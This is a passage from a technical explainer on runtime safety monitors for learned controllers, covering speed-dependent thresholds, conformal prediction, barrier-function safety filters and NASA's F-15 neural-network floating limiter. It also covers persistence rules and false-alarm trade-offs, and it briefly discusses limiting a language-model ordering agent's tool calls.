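| 2 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.00 m | 2.10 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.90 m | 2.25 m | 3.65 m |

At 2 m/s the vehicle needs 1.6 metres to stop, which puts the trigger at 2.1 metres. Raising the top speed to 3 m/s moves the trigger to 3.65 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

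A single fixed threshold is either dangerous at high speed or obstructive at low speed. If the designers keep it at 2.1 metres, a vehicle travelling at 3 m/s has only 1.2 metres left when its brakes take hold but needs 2.25 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s. If they fix the threshold at 3.65 metres, the fallback stops a vehicle moving at 0.5 m/s almost three metres earlier than necessary, and the vehicle can never get close enough to load a shelf. They could instead keep the 2.1-metre threshold and cap the speed at 2 m/s, but then the vehicle loses a third of its top speed even in an empty aisle.

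A threshold that varies with speed avoids these drawbacks, but it depends on an accurate speed reading. If the vehicle is moving at 3 m/s and the sensor reads 2 m/s, the monitor will wait until the distance falls to 2.1 metres and the vehicle will crash. The ASTM standard notes that changing limits need continual recalculation, may be imprecise and may need an extra safety margin.

The formula also assumes a dry floor and a stationary obstacle. If a wet floor halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the trigger distance at 2 m/s rises from 2.1 to 3.1 metres. If the obstacle is a worker walking towards the vehicle at 1 m/s, the worker covers 1.3 metres in the time the vehicle takes to stop on a dry floor, so the trigger distance becomes 3.4 metres.

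### Where the numbers come from

Engineers can calculate the stopping distance from physics, but they still have to decide which hazards need a limit, and hazard analysis is a systematic way to do this. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They can also take each component in turn and ask what happens if it fails, which is called failure mode and effects analysis. He and Schumann took their limits on camera faults from these two methods, and their safety limits from a broader risk analysis.

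Physics also doesn't determine how much margin people will accept. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system measures its margin as "time available", which is zero when a pull-up would just scrape the ground. For a study in 1995, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and began a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From these results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds available. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would make pilots switch the system off. The pilots could supply the 1.5-second figure because they knew what a late recovery feels like, but nobody has comparable experience of how a new neural network fails.

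Data can reveal limits that neither method would suggest. He and Schumann simulated taxi runs at different times of day with a network trained only on images from 9 a.m. Its success rate rose towards noon and dropped after 2 p.m. because the aircraft then cast a shadow on the runway. They therefore allowed the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. This limit uses the time of day as a proxy for the shadow. On a runway that points in another direction, the shadow would fall elsewhere at the same hour, so engineers would have to work out the limit again.

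Each simulated run took about three minutes, so He and Schumann could not try every condition. Their software fitted a statistical model to the runs completed so far and chose new ones near the suspected boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The resulting boundary can be a curve, so the monitor can, for example, check the aircraft's starting position and heading against an ellipse instead of two separate limits.

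*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) combines physics with data. In one example, an aircraft with noisy sensors must keep a minimum distance from vehicles on the runway while landing. Knowledge such as Newton's laws determines which movements are possible, and simulated runs supply a range for the probability of each. The monitor calculates the highest risk of a violation consistent with those ranges and raises an alarm if that risk exceeds a threshold. In the paper's benchmarks, this worked better than learning a monitor directly from the same amount of data. But the monitor is sure to err on the side of caution only if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges.

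### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain a simple version, split conformal prediction, in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Suppose a model predicts how far the vehicle will travel before it stops, given its speed and load. Engineers fit the model to one set of recorded stops and keep a separate set of *m* stops for calibration. They calculate the size of the model's error on each calibration stop and sort these errors from smallest to largest. They also choose an acceptable miss rate α. Let *q* be the error at position

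k = (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.

The range for a new stop is the model's prediction plus or minus *q*. With 99 calibration stops and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.15 metres and the model predicts 1.6 metres, the range is 1.45 to 1.75 metres.

Write *X* for the new input, *Y* for the true value and C(*X*) for the range. The guarantee is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds for any model and any distribution of data, provided that the recorded examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that "the distribution of the examples does not depend on their order" (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). Independent examples from one unchanging source satisfy this condition. When the condition holds, the new stop's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest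 calibration error. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the ranges are wide.

The guaranteed probability is an average over all the calibration sets and new cases that might arise, so a range can meet the guarantee and still fail in most cases of one kind. Suppose nine stops in ten are on dry floors and the rest are on wet ones. A 90 per cent range could contain the true distance for 95 per cent of dry stops but only 45 per cent of wet ones, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9.

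Very small miss rates require a lot of data. With 99 calibration stops and α = 0.001, *k* would be 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the method returns an infinite range. A finite range at that miss rate requires at least 999 calibration stops. A miss rate of one in a billion would require about a billion. The same obstacle prevents aircraft safety from being established by testing alone.

Exchangeability is also a stronger assumption than it may appear. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns against confusing a method that works for any distribution with one that works when the distribution changes. Many changes over time or between environments break the assumption. A newly polished floor would do so, and so would continual learning, because errors made by last month's model do not describe this month's. (Some methods move the limits as new data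 arrive.)

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

Suppose engineers set the range to the middle 90 per cent of the speeds at which vehicles passed workers last year. If vehicles usually passed at 1.2 m/s, the check accepts that speed even if it is dangerous, and a cautious 0.2 m/s may fall outside the range and raise an alarm. Engineers can learn from the log which speeds were common, but not which were safe unless it also records collisions and near misses, and the worst of those may be too rare to appear. Even if every speed in the log had been safe, the check would still flag one in ten of them.

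Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that calibrating a threshold by testing does not make it a formal guarantee, and that such thresholds should not replace safety limits that engineers have established formally. Data are more useful for estimating a quantity within such a limit. The conformal range above has an upper limit of 1.75 metres for the stopping distance, so the monitor could act at 0.5 + 1.75 = 2.25 metres instead of 2.1. If the assumption holds, on average at most one stop in ten would then end too close to the obstacle. Designers who want fewer such stops can choose a smaller α and accept an earlier trigger.

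### Barrier functions and safety filters

A monitor can adjust each output just enough to keep the machine inside the safe set, instead of waiting for a threshold to be reached and then braking. This requires a barrier function, *h*, a function of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at speed *v* from distance *d* and can slow by at most one unit of speed per unit of time. Its barrier function is h = 2d − v², which is zero or more exactly when the vehicle can still stop in time.

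A safety filter uses *h* to find the acceptable action nearest to the one the policy proposes. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the usual form. If *u*₀ is the proposed action and *x* the current state, the filter chooses the action *u* that solves

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* would change under action *u*, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly far inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. A machine that starts inside therefore stays inside, as long as the model of its motion is right and some available action always meets the condition. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function if such an action exists in every state where the filter has to work.

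For the warehouse vehicle, this example ignores the delay and assumes the policy sets the speed directly. The distance left before the vehicle breaks its bound is h = d − 0.5, which falls at rate v. If γ(h) = h, with time in seconds, the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. At 1.5 metres from an obstacle, the limit is 1 m/s, so the filter reduces a proposed speed of 1.6 m/s to 1 m/s but leaves 0.8 m/s unchanged. A vehicle travelling at 2 m/s starts to slow at 2.5 metres and keeps slowing as it approaches the 0.5-metre line.

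γ determines how early the filter acts. With γ(h) = 2h, the vehicle may keep its 2 m/s until it is 1.5 metres away, but the filter then requires an initial deceleration of 4 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. No action satisfies both the safety condition and the limits of the brakes, so the calculation has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for where this conflict can occur in systems with linear dynamics and linear safety limits. For some of these systems, the filter reduces to an exact formula that caps the output, as in the warehouse example.

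Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, address a practical obstacle, which is that *h* can be hard to find. Engineers have well-established methods for computing a set within which a controller can always keep a machine, but filters built directly on such a set usually intervene only at its boundary. Wabersich and colleagues convert the set into a barrier function with one parameter that controls how aggressively the filter intervenes. The guarantee assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds. They also offer a learned approximation for machines that must respond very quickly, but the guarantee belongs to the exact version. (A barrier function that engineers fit to data raises the further question of whether it still holds when conditions change.)

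The monitor can also use a simulation instead of a formula for the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues describe simulating the fallback from the state the proposed action would lead to. If the simulated vehicle stops safely, the monitor accepts the action. This works for machines too complicated for an explicit boundary, and engineers can update the simulation when the environment changes. However, the simulation can become less accurate as the recovery gets longer.

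### Clipping, rejection and replacement

Suppose a vehicle's policy proposes 1.4 m/s beside a worker, where the limit is 0.5 m/s. Clipping moves the output to the nearest limit, so the vehicle travels at 0.5 m/s. Rejection discards the proposal. Replacement substitutes the fallback's output, which might be 0.2 m/s or a full stop.

Clipping an output to the nearest permitted value works well when a policy chooses speeds slightly above the limit, but it can hide a serious fault. If a memory fault produces a command of 40 m/s in an empty aisle, clipping reduces it to the 2 m/s limit, and the vehicle sets off at that speed with no sign that anything is wrong. The ASTM standard allows the input manager to drop invalid incoming values, bring them into range or mark them as out of range. Designers who clip outputs should at least record each correction, and they should treat impossible values as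 evidence of a fault.

Clipping each output separately also ignores limits on combinations. A speed of 1.5 m/s and a turning radius of one metre may each be acceptable, but together they could tip the load. A safety filter can find the nearest acceptable pair, but which pair is nearest depends on how the designers weigh a change in speed against a change in steering. If they weigh these badly, the filter may widen the turn and send the vehicle into the shelving when it should have slowed the vehicle down.

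Rejecting a proposal works when the decision can wait. For instance, a bank can refer a doubtful loan application to a member of staff. A moving vehicle can't wait for a better proposal, so the monitor must replace any proposal it rejects.

Replacement is predictable. The F-16's system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g instead of searching for the ideal escape route. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew it from training. But an abrupt switch can wear out machinery and alarm passengers, even when the original proposal was only slightly unacceptable. According to Hobbs and colleagues, filters that seek the nearest safe action intervene more smoothly but generally need more computing power.

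In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared such methods on policies that were learning by trial and error in simulation. The main task was to steady a simplified drone that could move only in a vertical plane. Replacement swaps each unsafe action for a randomly chosen safe one, projection swaps it for the nearest safe one, and masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. They ran five learning algorithms ten times each. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while unprotected policies continued to break the limits even after their performance had settled. Replacement produced the highest average reward of the three and intervened less often than projection. Penalising the policy whenever the safety check changed its action improved the results further.

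One likely reason is that projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the policy gets too much of its experience there. Random replacement spreads that experience more widely. This helps only while the policy is still learning, and a warehouse owner would probably not want a vehicle to pick safe speeds at random. The perfect safety record also depended on an accurate model of the drone and on disturbances that stayed within known bounds. Krasowski and colleagues say these methods do not apply without such a model. Even with a model, computing the safe set can be hard, and one of the most general techniques becomes impractical beyond about four state variables.

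### Ranges for text and tool calls

A language-model agent that orders supplies for the warehouse produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something. Designers can limit these calls with a schema that specifies which fields a call must contain and the type of each, such as an item code and a whole-number quantity. They can also restrict the agent to a list of approved suppliers and cap each order at £200. The running total has to be capped as well, or the agent could spend £1,000 by placing five orders.

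A call can satisfy all these rules and still be wrong. If the agent confuses two item codes, it may order £90 worth of the wrong gloves from an approved supplier. Zheng and colleagues warn that information can match the required format even when its meaning is wrong. They want the interfaces between learned components and the rest of a system to specify units, sources and uncertainty, and to allow "unknown" as an answer. An agent that could not identify the gloves could then answer "unknown" instead of supplying the most likely code.

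Replacing an output with the nearest acceptable one often doesn't work here. Krasowski and colleagues note that the distance between actions may be impossible to define when they are separate options rather than points on a scale. If the agent names a supplier that is not on the list, the approved supplier with the most similar name may be an unrelated business. Clipping a £500 payment to £200 leaves a bill partly unpaid. Rejecting the call and giving the reason is usually better, because the agent can then try again or a person can decide. Masking also works well here, because designers can give the agent access only to the tools and suppliers its task requires.

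Free text is harder to bound. Software can check an answer's length or look for forbidden phrases, but neither test shows whether the advice is sound. Designers can have a second model score the answer and set a minimum score. The check is then a comparison of numbers again, but the second model is also learned and can make mistakes.

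## What happened when limits were put on a neural network that learned in flight?

Engineers can limit a model's outputs and, if the model keeps learning in operation, its learning too. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center did both in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which put a neural network on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The network's parameters changed during flight, whereas the runway-steering networks described earlier had finished training before their tests. NASA wanted a system that could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft without information about what had broken.

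*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports on flights in 2006. The team simulated damage in two ways. One froze the left stabilator, a movable tail surface that helps control pitch (nose up or down) and roll. The other changed how the canards, small movable wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable.

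### What the network adjusted

The pilot's stick movements first went through a reference model, a formula for how a healthy aircraft should respond. A controller calculated the control-surface movements that would produce that response, then corrected them when the aircraft responded differently. Three small networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw (nose left or right), added further corrections. Each network's output was a weighted sum of its inputs.

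Bosworth lists seven weights for pitch in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. Three changed how strongly the aircraft reacted to the pilot's command and to errors in following it. The other four added a reaction to the angle of the airflow, offset a steady imbalance, or countered the effects of roll and yaw on pitch.

The software updated each weight 80 times a second, using the rule

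Ẇ = −G(eB + L|e|W).

*W* is the weight, Ẇ is its rate of change, *e* is the error signal and *B* is the input that the weight multiplies. *G* sets the speed of learning. The first term changes the weight faster when the error or the input is large. The second pulls the weight back towards zero, with a strength set by *L*. If the error stays positive, *B* stays at 1 and *L* is 0.5, the weight settles at −*B*/*L*, or −2. Without the second term, it would keep moving for as long as the error lasted.

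The team added two firmer restraints. Weight limits gave each weight a fixed minimum and maximum. For example, the weight on the pilot's pitch command could not go below −0.5. Dead zones stopped the network from learning from small errors, which occur in normal flight and could otherwise keep the weights changing constantly. The team flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres without failures in a simulator and set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors they observed. If those errors reached 10 units, the network would learn only from errors above 12.

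### Why the first monitor failed

The network ran on a single experimental computer with no backup, while the aircraft's ordinary control software ran on four redundant channels. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, explain that the main worry was a hardover, a faulty command that drives a control surface rapidly to an extreme and holds it there. The conventional control software served as the fallback. The pilots required that any switch to it should change the aircraft's acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight. (One g is the acceleration due to gravity, and a pilot in level flight feels 1 g.)

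The first monitor set acceptable ranges for the aircraft's speed, altitude, angles, rates of rotation and accelerations, and switched to the fallback if any of them went out of range. When the team simulated a pitch-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. The team judged both results unacceptable. The monitor had two sets of limits, and the wider set allowed 1 g sideways, twice the change that the pilots would accept during a switch.

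The 6 g figure doesn't match the published limits, which are 2.1 g in the narrower set and 5 g in the wider one. Larson and colleagues repeat the 5 g limit in the version NASA published in July 2009. The monitor may have tripped late, or the team may have changed the limit after the simulation. Either way, the aircraft went at least 4.5 g beyond the point where the monitor was supposed to protect it.

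A lower limit would have tripped earlier, but it would also have ruled out ordinary hard turns. The monitor checked the aircraft's motion, so it reacted too late, when the aircraft was already pitching up quickly. Its replacement, the floating limiter, checked the network's commands before they could move the aircraft.

### How the floating limiter worked

The limiter had to allow large corrections, because a damaged aircraft might need them, but block a sudden and sustained one. It did this with a window around the network's command. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the rule for the window's upper edge, which they calculate at every time step as the smaller of

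- the current command plus Δ, and
- the previous upper edge plus *R* times the time elapsed.

The lower edge follows the same rule in reverse. Δ is the distance from the command to either edge when the window is centred, and *R*, the drift rate, is the fastest that an edge can move outwards. Small commands inside the window can change at any speed. The window follows a slow change, such as the gradual correction needed to balance an aircraft with a frozen stabilator. A fast change in one direction reaches the edge, and the limiter holds the command there.

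When the network's command reaches the edge of the limiter's window, a persistence counter starts and the limiter signals the network to stop learning. If the command moves back inside the window, the counter returns to zero. If it stays at the edge too long, the system disengages the network and returns to conventional control. The system also disengages the network if the command goes outside a fixed outer range. This range is necessary because a command that grows slowly enough never touches the window's edge, however large it gets.

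Larson and colleagues give the settings for pitch. The commands are angular accelerations, measured in degrees per second squared (deg/s²). Δ was 52 deg/s², the initial drift rate 1 deg/s² per second, the persistence time 0.10 seconds and the outer range 300 deg/s² in either direction. The table of settings doesn't define Δ, but in the 2004 formula it is half the width of the window. If it means the same here, the window initially runs from −52 to +52 deg/s².

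Suppose a fault makes the network's command jump from zero to 200 deg/s². That is inside the outer range, so the network stays engaged, but the limiter passes on only 52 deg/s². Over the next 0.10 seconds the edge of the window drifts up to 52.1, and then the network disengages. Even if the aircraft responded perfectly, it would have gained only about 5 degrees per second of pitch rate, compared with 20 without the limiter. If Δ were the full width of the window, the limiter would pass on just 26 deg/s² and the aircraft would gain half as much.

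### Before, during and after a failure

The initial settings would have been too tight for an aircraft that had just lost the use of a stabilator, because the network would have to make large corrections quickly. The team therefore gave the limiter three phases: tight when the network first engaged, looser for three seconds after a failure, and changed again once the failure had stabilised. The table shows the pitch settings for a stabilator frozen at its normal position in level flight. The last two columns are calculated from the formula, starting each time from a command of zero.

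| Phase | Drift rate (deg/s² per second) | Largest command passed on during a 0.10-second hardover | Largest steady rise over three seconds that never touches the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 1 | 52.1 deg/s² | 3 deg/s² |
| First three seconds after it | 50 | 57 deg/s² | 150 deg/s² |
| Later | 90 | 61 deg/s² | 270 deg/s² |

The limiter restrains a sudden jump almost equally well in every phase. But after a failure, a faulty command that rises steadily can get close to the outer range in three seconds without starting the persistence counter. This risk comes from letting the network make large corrections when the aircraft needs them.

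The team also chose different drift rates for different failures, which they could do because they were simulating the failures and knew which one was coming. For one group of canard failures, for example, the drift rate for pitch stayed at 1 throughout. The network was supposed to work without knowing the failure in advance, so its monitor depended on information that would not be available after real damage.

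### Results in simulation

The floating limiter greatly reduced the peak vertical acceleration in simulated hardovers.

| Simulated condition | Without the floating limiter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch-up hardover, with the first monitor for comparison | 10.5 g | 2.3 g |
| Hardover after a canard failure | 11 g | 2.5 g |
| Hardover after the left stabilator froze | 8.5 g | 2.5 g |

The second and third tests began in level flight at 1 g, so with the limiter the change was about 1.5 g, within the pilots' limit of 2 g. In the canard test without the limiter, predicted loads on the front of the fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of the design limit. With the limiter, they stayed well below 80 per cent, the most the team allowed.

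A hardover might be more dangerous at one point in a manoeuvre than at another. Larson and colleagues therefore repeated each simulated manoeuvre, inserting the fault half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs.

The limiter also switched the network off needlessly in these simulations. In a few cases with the largest failures, it did so almost as soon as the network engaged, or partway through a manoeuvre. The simulator had been using scripted stick movements. The team solved the problem by replacing them with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's odd behaviour. This was a reasonable correction if pilots always compensate in that way, but it means the false-alarm rate depended on the pilot as well as the network.

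Napolitano and colleagues had earlier designed a more elaborate monitor, with bounds based on the average and spread of recent values. They considered 36 signals, including the network's outputs, the sum of its weights and how fast the weights were changing. None was redundant in their simulations. In one failure, the network's output crossed its bound while the sum of its weights did not, and in another the reverse happened. Because a simpler monitor was easier to validate, they nevertheless cut the list to six signals: the three network outputs and the three errors in following the commanded rotation. They argued that tighter settings could make up for slower detection but would cause more false alarms.

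Bomben and colleagues describe another monitor that the team wanted to use on board, which would have estimated the loads on the aircraft's structure directly. The model needed more memory than the flight computer had, so the team used it on the ground instead. They later had to adjust its limits after comparing its predictions with measurements from flight, so they concluded that it would not have been accurate enough to use on board anyway.

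### Results in flight

All these hardover results came from simulation. The flights tested whether the limiter would interfere with a working network, and it mostly did not. Bomben and colleagues report no nuisance trips with normal piloting and a few disengagements during aggressive flying. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS*, likewise attributes the only safety disengagements to very aggressive pilot inputs.

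The simulator predicted the aircraft's behavior fairly well. When Larson and colleagues fed it a pilot's recorded movements from a flight with a frozen stabilator, its predictions closely matched the aircraft's motion. However, the canard failures were less severe in flight than in simulation, so the network had less to correct.

With those canard failures, learning made the aircraft more stable. Bosworth measured the phase margin, which indicates how much extra delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. For the most severe failure flown with learning on, the margin was 46 degrees, compared with 17 with it off.

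But the weights did not settle. The pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed to measure the aircraft's response, and this test caused large changes in the weights. When the pilot repeated it, the weight on the pitch command reached its limit of −0.5. The aircraft now followed the reference model more closely, but its stability margin at high frequencies had shrunk. Bosworth warns that continued learning could eventually have set off vibrations in the structure. The learning rule used tracking error as a proxy for good control and did not measure stability directly, so it could reduce the error while making the aircraft less stable. The floating limiter might not have caught this, since it checked the size and speed of commands.

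### When the dead zones got in the way

Results with the frozen stabilator were more mixed. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes asked two pilots to fly in formation with another aircraft and rate how easy it was, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Learning generally improved the pitch response, and in one case pitch commands also caused about 30 per cent less unwanted roll. But one pilot rated sideways control 7 in two of the three stabilator tests with learning on, because of a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging.

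To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights measured in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. A weight that made the pitch controls react to roll was mainly responsible. They also found that changing one weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5, the edge of its permitted range, restored a normal roll response with no apparent drawback.

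The network hadn't made this change because the dead zone had removed every error that could have prompted it. Even while the aircraft was oscillating, its roll errors were less than 120 per cent of those seen in moderately aggressive flying with a healthy aircraft, which was too small for the network to learn from. The oscillation was still a serious problem for a pilot trying to hold a precise position.

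During the formation flights, the weight on the pitch command again reached its limit of −0.5, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a wider limit might have allowed better pitch control. In the canard test, the same limit had stopped the weight from moving further while the stability margin was shrinking. A fixed limit on one weight cannot suit both situations, because the best value depends on the failure and on the other weights.

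A mathematical proof also showed that the tracking error and the weights would remain bounded. This ruled out errors that grow without limit, but an aircraft can oscillate within the bounds and still be hard to fly.

### The redesigned network

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, traced part of the trouble to the network's inputs. One input was calculated from almost the same error that drove the learning, so the two usually had the same sign and their product kept pushing that input's weight in one direction. Delays of 50 to 62.5 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer made this worse, because the aircraft always lagged slightly behind the pilot's command and the lag counted as an error. The weight grew until the controls overreacted and the aircraft oscillated, which created more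 error and made the weight grow faster. The engineers had added the weight limits and large dead zones to contain this growth.

The dead zones also stopped some weights in the roll network from changing when they should have changed along with others that kept moving. Each of the 23 learning signals had its own dead zone, and in that network one dead zone blocked almost everything while another let nearly everything through.

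The new version removed the troublesome input and used one dead zone per network. For roll, the network ignored errors below 2 degrees per second. A decay term shrank every weight slightly at each update, and learning slowed down during large manoeuvres according to

Ĝ = G/(1 + BᵀRB),

where *B* is now the full list of inputs and *R* sets how much each one counts. When BᵀRB is 3, for example, the network learns at a quarter of its normal speed. The team also gave the yaw network a measure of how far the aircraft was slipping sideways.

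In flights with the left stabilator frozen, the largest roll-rate error in the example shown was about 14 degrees per second both without learning and with the old network, and 7 with the new one. Pilots rated precise formation flying harder with the old network (5 on average) than without learning (4), and easiest with the new network (3). Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. They also changed several things at once, so the flights do not show how much the smaller dead zones contributed.

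NASA used a floating limiter with both versions of the network. The limiter checked only the network's output commands, so engineers could replace the inputs and the learning rule without needing a new kind of monitor. The dead zones had to change because they were part of the learning process and their sizes were based on the behaviour of an undamaged aircraft. For future work on an F/A-18, Bosworth proposed running the learning software on several redundant computers to reduce the risk of a hardover from a single computer fault. Bosworth also proposed giving the software measurements of structural loads, which the F-15's limiter could restrain only indirectly.

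## When should a crossed limit trigger intervention?

NASA's floating limiter waited a tenth of a second after a command reached the edge of its window before switching the network off. A monitor that intervenes at every crossing will also intervene when an error in its own readings looks like a crossing. A fast monitor takes many readings, so it has many chances to make such an error.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's monitor checks ten times a second for a person in its path, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of detecting someone who isn't there. The monitor makes 600 checks a minute, so it raises about six false alarms a minute. The vehicle therefore brakes unnecessarily about once every ten seconds, even though 99 per cent of the checks are correct.

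### Waiting for three crossings

Designers can use a persistence rule, which makes the monitor wait until several checks in a row have crossed the limit. If the monitor runs ten checks a second, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that three given checks are all wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million. Requiring three in a row therefore reduces false alarms to about one every 28 hours.

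But errors usually aren't independent. If glare makes the camera software falsely detect a person, the next image, a tenth of a second later, probably contains the same glare. Suppose 1 per cent of checks are still wrong overall, but after each wrong check the next has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong too. Errors then come in runs that last two checks on average, and about three runs begin each minute. A quarter of these runs last three checks or more, so the vehicle brakes unnecessarily about once every 80 seconds.

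In October 2008, repeated errors from one faulty sensor unit defeated a timing rule on a Qantas Airbus A330. The aircraft had three units that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight computers normally averaged two of the readings and used the third as a check. If one of the two strayed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The rule handled single spikes, but the faulty unit sent several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers then pitched the aircraft nose-down, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board.

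The rule had a good record, since this was the only such case in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB knew of three faults in the units in more than 128 million hours of operation, and two of them involved the same unit, so the faults were not independent.

Waiting for three crossings in a row instead of one also takes another 0.2 seconds. At 2 m/s the vehicle travels 0.4 metres in that time, so its trigger distance has to rise from 2.1 to 2.5 metres. This assumes that the monitor detects a real person in every check. If it detects the person only half the time, three detections in a row take 14 checks on average, or about 1.4 seconds. A fault that shows up in exactly two of every three checks never produces three crossings in a row. Designers can instead require three crossings in the last five checks, which catches that fault but lets through more false alarms.

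The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had a confirmation delay. The National Transportation Safety Board found that when the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber said it added the delay because of concerns about false alarms. In the crash, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 miles per hour. At the hardest braking the software allowed, the car needed about 27 metres to stop and had about 22, but braking at once would still have reduced its speed. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software began only a gradual slowdown because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften a collision, a design Uber later changed.

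### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

How sure the monitor should be before it acts depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a fault is real, given everything the monitor has observed. Let C_miss be the cost of ignoring a real fault and C_false the cost of a false alarm. If the monitor does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it intervenes and the intervention works, the only expected cost is that of a needless intervention, (1 − p) × C_false. It should therefore intervene when

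p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false, or equivalently p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed fault does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the break-even probability of a fault is 1 in 101. Intervening at that threshold is still justified, even though about 100 of every 101 interventions will turn out to be unnecessary. If the intervention prevents the harm only half the time, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 51.

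The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse a chosen threshold assumes a missed breach is than a needless intervention. Asaadi and colleagues built a runway monitor that treated its two-metre limit as broken when the probability of a breach reached 30 per cent. If that alone decided whether to stop the aircraft, the threshold would make sense only if a missed breach were about 2.3 times as bad as a needless stop. That ratio seems low for an aircraft about to leave a runway, although in their system a further calculation chose between stopping and slowing.

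The probability *p* depends on how rare real cases are as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a person is in the vehicle's path in one check in 10,000, and the monitor detects 99 per cent of real cases and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In a million checks, the monitor then detects 99 of the 100 real cases and gives 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 crossings are real, or 1 in 102, which is just below the break-even probability. A second crossing, if its errors are independent of the first, raises the probability to about 50 per cent. The cost rule therefore supports waiting for exactly two crossings in this example, whereas a persistence rule alone leaves the number to the designers' judgement.

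The consequences of mistakes are hard to quantify. Skurka and colleagues note that risk usually means probability multiplied by impact. Their monitor uses only probability, so the threshold has to account for impact. The ASTM standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, avoids quantifying the consequences. It recommends that designers state an acceptable false-alarm rate in the specification for the whole aircraft and set the trigger threshold to meet it.

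### Adding up evidence without adding up false alarms

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm to, say, 5 per cent for a single check of the data. If the monitor repeats the test ten times a second, it will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising one, however often the monitor checks the data.

After each check, the monitor calculates an evidence factor *E*, a number that is zero or more. Factors above 1 count against the claim that the system is behaving acceptably, and factors below 1 count in its favour. Designers must choose the factors so that, if the claim is true, the next one averages at most 1 whatever has happened so far. The monitor multiplies the factors together,

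M_t = E₁ × E₂ × … × E_t,

and raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability the designers will accept. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. A steady factor of 1.2 gives 18.5 after 16 checks and 22.2 after 17, so the alarm comes at step 17. A single factor of 0.5 along the way would delay the alarm by five steps, to step 22.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If the system is behaving acceptably, the probability that the running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α:

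P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

We can see why by imagining a gambler who starts with £1, bets against the claim at fair odds or worse, and stops if she ever has £20. If she reached £20 more than one time in 20, she would finish with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a game that doesn't favour her.

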